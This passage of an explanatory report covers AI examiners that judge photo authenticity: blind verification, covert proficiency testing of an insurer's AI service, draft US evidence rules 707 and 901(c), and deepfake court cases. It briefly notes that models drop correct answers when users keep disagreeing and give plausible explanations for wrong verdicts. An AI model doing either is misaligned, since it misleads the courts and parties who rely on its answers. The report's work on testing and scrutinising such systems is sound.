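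The comparison isn't quite even, because the independent procedure needed a second person in 22% to 49% of cases, while the advised person worked alone. Berger and colleagues also simulated the procedure by recombining existing answers. Still, the comparison shows that people can be more useful as separate examiners than as judges of the AI's advice.

The procedure would work badly for an AI examiner that rarely flags anything. On images from Gemini-3-Pro-Image, Tan and colleagues' participants caught 48.5% of fakes and the model Gemini 3 Pro caught 7%. If their errors were independent, the procedure would catch about 27%, far fewer than one person would catch alone, because the model's answer would so often match that of a person who had been fooled. Weighing each answer by its measured likelihood ratio would be better. The model flagged none of the genuine photographs, so a "fake" verdict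 from it deserves attention even if a person disagrees, though a "real" verdict should not overrule anyone.

Showing reviewers the AI's evidence without its verdict is a possible compromise. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims that an AI was unsure about, with different kinds of help from it. Seeing only search results and selected evidence improved their accuracy when the AI's hidden verdict was right and didn't reduce it when the verdict was wrong. Other kinds of help that improved accuracy more when the AI was right also reduced it more when the AI was wrong. For a photograph, reviewers could see a noise map or an earlier copy without the AI's conclusion, but the result may not carry over. *Fooling the Mind Twice* (2026), a study of deepfake videos, found that people kept making errors even after feedback on the same items, and it leaves open whether a detector's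 output would help them.

### Blind verification

In *blind verification*, a second examiner repeats the examination without knowing the first result. The verifiers in the Mayfield case all knew the first examiner's result. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory in Texas, introduced blind verification for firearms in 2015 (Houston Forensic Science Center, 2015).

Even if the form omits the AI's result, an expert who receives only photographs that the AI called "edited" can guess it, so the insurer should mix in some that the AI called unaltered. Checking those also reveals fakes that the AI missed.

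The expert should receive the same working copy, neutral question and task-relevant information as the AI examiner, and record a final written answer before anyone compares the two. If they disagree, the report should include both answers. Discussing the disagreement may then reveal its cause, such as one of them testing the wrong copy, but an agreement reached this way doesn't count as an independent second opinion. The same rules apply to an AI checker, which also needs a new session without the first report.

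Blind verification doesn't remove errors that come from the item itself. Mayfield's print did resemble Daoud's, and a blind examiner might have made the same mistake. Two experts trained the same way may also misread the same compression artefact. The laboratory therefore needs to know how often its whole procedure, including verification, produces the wrong answer.

### Slipping known items into ordinary work

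Most proficiency tests are open, so examiners know they are being tested and may take more care. In a *blind proficiency test*, the laboratory makes up a case with a known answer and sends it through the usual channels. The Houston Forensic Science Center began doing this in toxicology in September 2015. By November 2016, according to the center (2016), analysts in five sections could not tell from the paperwork whether a case was real.

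The tests need both authentic and fake items. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* describes a comparable mix of 317 blind cases submitted by July 2018, of which 89 contained no alcohol and 228 contained one of five known concentrations.

Houston's firearms section reported on 51 blind cases, with 570 separate determinations, between December 2015 and June 2021. None of the results was unsatisfactory, but examiners answered "inconclusive" 40.3% of the time when the correct answer was "same gun" or "different guns". By the rule of thumb for tests without errors, no failures in 51 cases is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6% of cases. Examiners also sometimes recognised the mock cases, so their ordinary work may be somewhat less careful. Even so, *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* calls the programme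 a major breakthrough because it can produce the error rates that most forensic disciplines lack.

Blind tests are even more useful for an AI service, because its operator can replace the model or change its hidden instructions without telling anyone. A validation test from June may be a poor guide to the system in use in December. Faults outside the model can also change the results unnoticed. In Singh and colleagues' system, a hardware-dependent software fault disabled one detector without producing an error message, and the same document received a 100% probability of being AI-generated on one run and 2% on another.

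The insurer could test its service as follows:

1. Prepare new genuine and edited photographs of damaged goods every month, and keep the answers away from the staff who handle claims.
2. Submit them through the same messaging service, account and prompt as real claims, at irregular times.
3. Record the answers and stated confidence, and remove the test claims before anyone pays them.
4. Compare the error rates with those from the original validation.
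5. Rerun a small fixed set of photographs every day, and investigate if the answers change more than they normally do between runs.

The fixed set can reveal a change quickly, but the service may have stored those photographs, so the monthly tests need new ones.

In the invented validation test from the previous section, the examiner answered "edited" with high confidence for 60% of edited photographs and 2% of genuine ones. Suppose the insurer slips 40 photographs of each kind into the examiner's work every month and raises an alarm if the examiner confidently flags 17 or fewer of the edited ones. If the examiner's rate of flagging edited photographs is still 60%, there would be a false alarm in about 2% of months. If an update had halved that rate to 30%, the alarm would go off in about 97% of months.

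A rise in false alarms is harder to notice because they are rare. Suppose the insurer also sets an alert for three or more false alarms among the 40 genuine photographs. The alert would detect a rise from 2% to 10% in about 78% of months, and would go off needlessly in about 5% of months if the rate were still 2%. Over several months the insurer would probably notice either change. It should stop reporting the old likelihood ratio of 30 until it has validated the new version, because if the hit rate has halved and the false-alarm rate has risen to 10%, the true ratio is 3.

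## Offering an AI verdict as evidence in court

Suppose the customer with the cracked television sues the insurer for refusing to pay. He offers his photograph as evidence, and the insurer offers its AI examiner's verdict that someone edited it. To be admitted in a US federal court, a photograph has to meet a much lower standard than an expert's opinion about it. It is unclear which standard applies to an AI verdict offered without an expert.

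### Authenticating an item and admitting an opinion

Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party *authenticates* an item by producing enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the item is what the party says it is, even if the judge is not convinced. The customer's testimony that he photographed his own television would normally be enough, and the insurer could still argue to the jury that the picture is fake.

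Rule 702 sets a higher standard for expert opinions. The insurer would have to persuade the judge that the opinion more likely than not meets four requirements:

1. It will help the jury.
2. It is based on sufficient facts or data.
3. It comes from reliable principles and methods.
4. It applies them reliably to the facts of the case.

The insurer's validation test would help meet the third requirement. Using the same prompt, model version and settings on the disputed photograph would help meet the fourth.

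A party offering a printout of the AI's answer must also authenticate the printout. Rule 902(13) allows the party to do this with a certificate instead of a witness. The certificate can show that the AI examiner gave this answer, but not that the answer is right.

Judge Jesse Furman chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules. His *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) explains that Rule 702 applies when a testifying expert relies on AI. The rule does not clearly apply if the insurer offers only a certificate, or calls an employee who "pressed the button" and doesn't know how the system works. A party might therefore avoid the stricter test by not calling an expert.

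The rule against hearsay probably doesn't fill this gap, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. A lawyer could question a chatbot in court, but its replies would be a poor test of its verdict, because models often abandon correct answers when someone keeps disagreeing.

### Draft Rule 707

The committee drafted Rule 707 for AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same conclusion from a human witness would fall under Rule 702. The output would have to meet Rule 702's four requirements. Under the version revised in May 2026, the party would also have to notify the other side and would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the result. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests that show a low error rate.

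That exception seems a poor fit for an authenticity verdict, because someone has to explain whether the test photographs resemble the disputed one. A "low rate of error" can also mislead when fakes are rare, so a judge needs separate error rates for real and fake items.

The committee's draft note adds that if nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. A party could overcome this with expert testimony about how developers trained the system and proof of a low error rate. An insurer that uses a commercial chatbot could measure its error rate but might know little about its training. The chatbot's own explanation wouldn't solve the problem, because models can generate plausible explanations for wrong verdicts.

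The committee published an earlier version in August 2025 and received 59 written comments by the deadline. Three supported it outright, 27 supported it with revisions and 27 opposed it. Many critics thought the term "machine-generated" was too broad, so the revised draft refers to "artificial intelligence". Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that the rule would probably encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, from Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ), raises the related problem that even if AI evidence satisfies the judge, the other side may be unable to test it at trial without an expert to cross-examine. The committee considered requiring an expert at trial in every case but preferred the more flexible version.

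The Department of Justice opposes Rule 707. It told the committee that parties were not yet offering AI evidence without experts, and that judges could already require an expert. Federal public defenders replied that they were seeing AI evidence offered without experts now. Nicole Owens, the federal defender for Idaho, gave the example of data from a phone. Copying the data may not require an expert, but using an AI tool to infer relationships from it is expert work. Similarly, a party might not need an expert to present metadata that a program extracts from a photograph, but would need one if the program labels the photograph fake.

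Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, pointed out that a judge can currently admit this kind of analysis through a lay witness without applying Rule 702. This is consistent with the Department's claim that judges can require an expert, because a judge may also choose not to.

### Draft Rule 901(c)

Draft Rule 901(c) concerns the disputed item itself. It has two steps:

1. The party who calls an item an AI fabrication must present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is one.
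2. If that party succeeds, the party offering the item must persuade the judge that it is more likely than not authentic.

The second step is the main change. At present, a witness who recognises the people in a video can be enough to get it before a jury, even if the other side has good evidence that the video is fake. Under the draft, recognition alone would ordinarily not be enough in that situation.

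The insurer's AI verdict might be enough on its own to get past the first step, depending on how common edited photographs are among claims. In the system's validation test, a confident "edited" answer had a likelihood ratio of about 30. That answer would make editing more likely than not only if more than about 1 claim in 31 involved an edited photograph, or 1 in 18 at the lower end of the ratio's range. The insurer would do better to offer other evidence as well, such as an earlier copy of the picture without the cracks.

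The draft also doesn't specify whether an AI verdict has to satisfy Rule 702 before it counts towards the first step. At the second step the judge decides the facts, and most evidence rules don't apply when judges decide preliminary questions. An untested detector score might therefore influence whether the jury sees a photograph, even if the jury could never be told the score.

Elizabeth Shapiro, who represents the Department of Justice on the committee, asked how anyone could complete the first step if deepfakes are undetectable. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts the committee's proposals, answered that other signs, such as the device an item came from, could be enough. Furman suspected the step might be too easy, since a defendant could simply swear he was not the person in the video. Capra replied that the judge would have to find such evidence sufficient. Some deepfakes can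 be detected, although detection rates vary greatly across models and generators.

Supporters of the draft argue that AI fakes are easy to make, hard to detect and unusually persuasive to jurors when they contain video or sound. Opponents answer that judges have long dealt with forgeries, that offering fabricated evidence is already a crime, and that a special rule might encourage baseless challenges and delay trials.

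### Fifteen judges out of 931

The Federal Judicial Center, the federal courts' research agency, surveyed all federal trial judges about deepfakes. About 45% (931 judges) replied, and 15 of them (1.6%) had dealt with a claim that an item was a deepfake. Among the rest, 82% would require some initial evidence before considering such a claim, and a narrow majority wanted the rules amended.

The survey is good evidence that challenges were rare in federal courts, but it doesn't show how rare deepfakes were, because unsuspected fakes go unchallenged. One respondent described a defendant who had pleaded guilty to fabricating audiovisual evidence that led to another person's indictment. The issue came up only at the forger's sentencing. Challenges may also be more common in state courts, which hear most family disputes.

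### The committee's decision and what followed

On 7 May 2026 the committee decided not to advance Rule 707 or to publish Rule 901(c) for comment. It planned to discuss both rules with technical experts and trial lawyers in the autumn. LexVisio's *Federal rules committee still reviewing AI expert witnesses* (2026) gives 15 October as the date of that discussion. According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

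Neither rule could take effect soon. Furman told the committee that even if it published Rule 901(c) in the summer of 2026, the rule could not take effect before December 2028. He expected the autumn meeting to add another year. In May, Bloomberg Law estimated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that Rule 707 was more than three years away. Until a new rule takes effect, federal judges have to apply Rules 901 and 702 case by case.

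### Deciding from the surrounding circumstances

Courts often decide whether an item is authentic without an opinion on its pixels. The Iowa Supreme Court did so on 9 October 2026 in *State v. Amyda*, which Brown (2026) summarises in *Claiming deepfake was not enough to get video evidence suppressed*. A woman had received a video of someone sexually abusing her while she slept. She recognised her bedroom, clothing and body, and a distinctive tattoo on the defendant's hand. The police never found the device that recorded the video and could not trace the file's history.

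The defendant argued that the prosecution needed a witness who had seen the events or could explain how the recording was made. The court disagreed and upheld his conviction, because the woman's detailed testimony was enough to authenticate the video. His lawyer had cited well-known deepfakes but offered no evidence that anyone had manipulated this one. The defendant would probably also have failed at the first step of draft Rule 901(c).

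Familiar details don't prove that a recording is authentic, as the altered photograph of Elon Musk at a state dinner showed. But the match in *Amyda* was much stronger evidence, because pictures of the dinner were public and far fewer people would have known what the woman's bedroom and the defendant's tattoo looked like.

Canada's new guidance, which doesn't bind judges, takes a similar approach. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, reports that the Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees the federal judiciary, published it on 20 October. Lee (2026), in *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence*, explains that under the guidance a challenge to an item of evidence needs support, such as unexplained edits, gaps in the file's history, a missing original or a reason to fabricate it. The guidance cites *R. v.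 Medow*, in which an Ontario court rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body camera footage.

The guidance also advises judges to look at who vouches for an item. A witness who says "I received this video from another person" can confirm where the file came from but not what happened in front of the camera. Similarly, storage logs can show that nobody changed a file after it was saved, but not that its content was genuine to begin with.

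### Evidence for the judge but not the examiner

A judge has to decide from all the evidence whether a photograph is authentic, and a motive to fabricate it is proper evidence. But the motive is task-irrelevant for the examiner, and if it influences the examiner's verdict, the judge will count it twice.

Litigation makes this separation harder to keep. To challenge the television photograph under a rule like 901(c), the insurer's lawyers would collect the customer's motive, the gaps in his account and the AI verdict in one document, and they might send a draft to the examiner as background. They should first get the examiner's locked report, or let a context manager extract the few technical facts the examiner needs. Likewise, the woman's recognition of the tattoo in *Amyda* should go to the court and not to anyone examining the video for signs of AI generation.

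A speaker quoted in Law Times' *Ontario judges weigh AI's risks and rewards in the courts* argues that people who have seen a deepfake will let it influence them even after learning that it is fake. On that view, judges may be influenced too, so someone other than the trial judge should decide whether the item is authentic. Draft Rule 901(c) would protect the jury from a fake that the judge recognises, but in a trial without a jury, the judge who excludes a video may also decide the case.

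### Detectors and fakes in actual disputes

Maura Grossman, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo who also teaches law, co-leads a Canadian project to build a free detection tool for courts. The tool combines several algorithms that vote on whether an item is AI-generated. The Canadian Press' *Building tool to help courts spot AI-generated evidence is 'challenging'* (2026) reports that Grossman has tried it twice in real-life situations, and that both times the algorithms disagreed too much to be helpful. She attributes this partly to social media sites and email, which change files when people share them. The original may be gone by the time of a lawsuit. She thinks even a better tool would need someone who can testify about the reasons for its conclusion.

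The Canadian guidance allows judges to use a detector's result only as an aid. According to Lee, it describes commercial detectors as useful for screening but not reliable enough to settle whether an item is real, especially for high-quality video. A party relying on a detector should explain its method and error rates through expert evidence. The guidance also warns judges against relying on their own visual inspection, since the flaws that reveal a fake today may disappear.

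Capra told the committee about two American decisions that draft Rule 901(c) would have changed. A New York appeals court excluded a video as an insufficiently authenticated deepfake. A dissenting judge objected that the majority was making parties prove their evidence was not fake. A federal court in Virginia accepted a witness's testimony as enough to authenticate a video despite a credible deepfake challenge.

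A finding that evidence was fabricated can decide a case. In *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California court found that videos appeared to be AI-generated and imposed terminating sanctions, which end a case as a penalty for misconduct. If a detector wrongly flags authentic evidence as fake, an honest party could lose the lawsuit and be accused of a crime.

When someone is prosecuted over a fake, the standard of proof is higher still. Sandle (2026), in *New Hampshire deepfake acquittal highlights evidentiary gap*, connects the acquittal in New Hampshire's first deepfake prosecution with the difficulty of proving that content is AI-generated. An acquittal alone doesn't show which part of the case the jury doubted.

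### What the other side should receive

The customer can't effectively challenge the insurer's AI verdict if all he gets is the word "edited" and a confidence of 95. He or his expert should be able to obtain:

| Material | What it helps to check |
|---|---|
| The original file and the copy the AI received | Whether cropping or compression affected the verdict |
| Every prompt, including saved instructions | Whether the question suggested an answer |
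| The model's name, version, settings and tools | Whether the insurer validated the same system |
| The order in which the AI received information, its first answer and the log of changes | Which information changed the verdict |
| Every run, including runs on other models | Whether the insurer chose the answer it liked |
| Error counts for real and fake items, with a description of the test | Whether the claimed strength applies to this photograph |

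A party can make an unstable verdict look firm if there is no record of every run. Suppose an AI examiner calls a particular genuine photograph "edited" in 20% of runs. A party that runs it ten times in separate sessions has an 89% chance of getting at least one "edited" verdict to show the court. The opponent needs to know about the other nine runs, and about any detector the party tried but left out of its report.

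Under the draft note to Rule 707, judges would consider whether the test conditions resembled the case, which records the system keeps or deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. They would also consider whether the opponent had received information comparable to what a human expert would have to disclose. The Canadian guidance encourages disclosing early and preserving files in their original format when authenticity is likely to be disputed.

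Access to the system matters as well as the records. The draft note mentions research licences that would let opponents and independent evaluators test the system. The customer's expert could then resubmit the photograph with a neutral question, along with pictures of other broken televisions whose history is known. If the provider has since withdrawn that version of the model, the expert can't repeat the examination and has to rely on the records the insurer kept.
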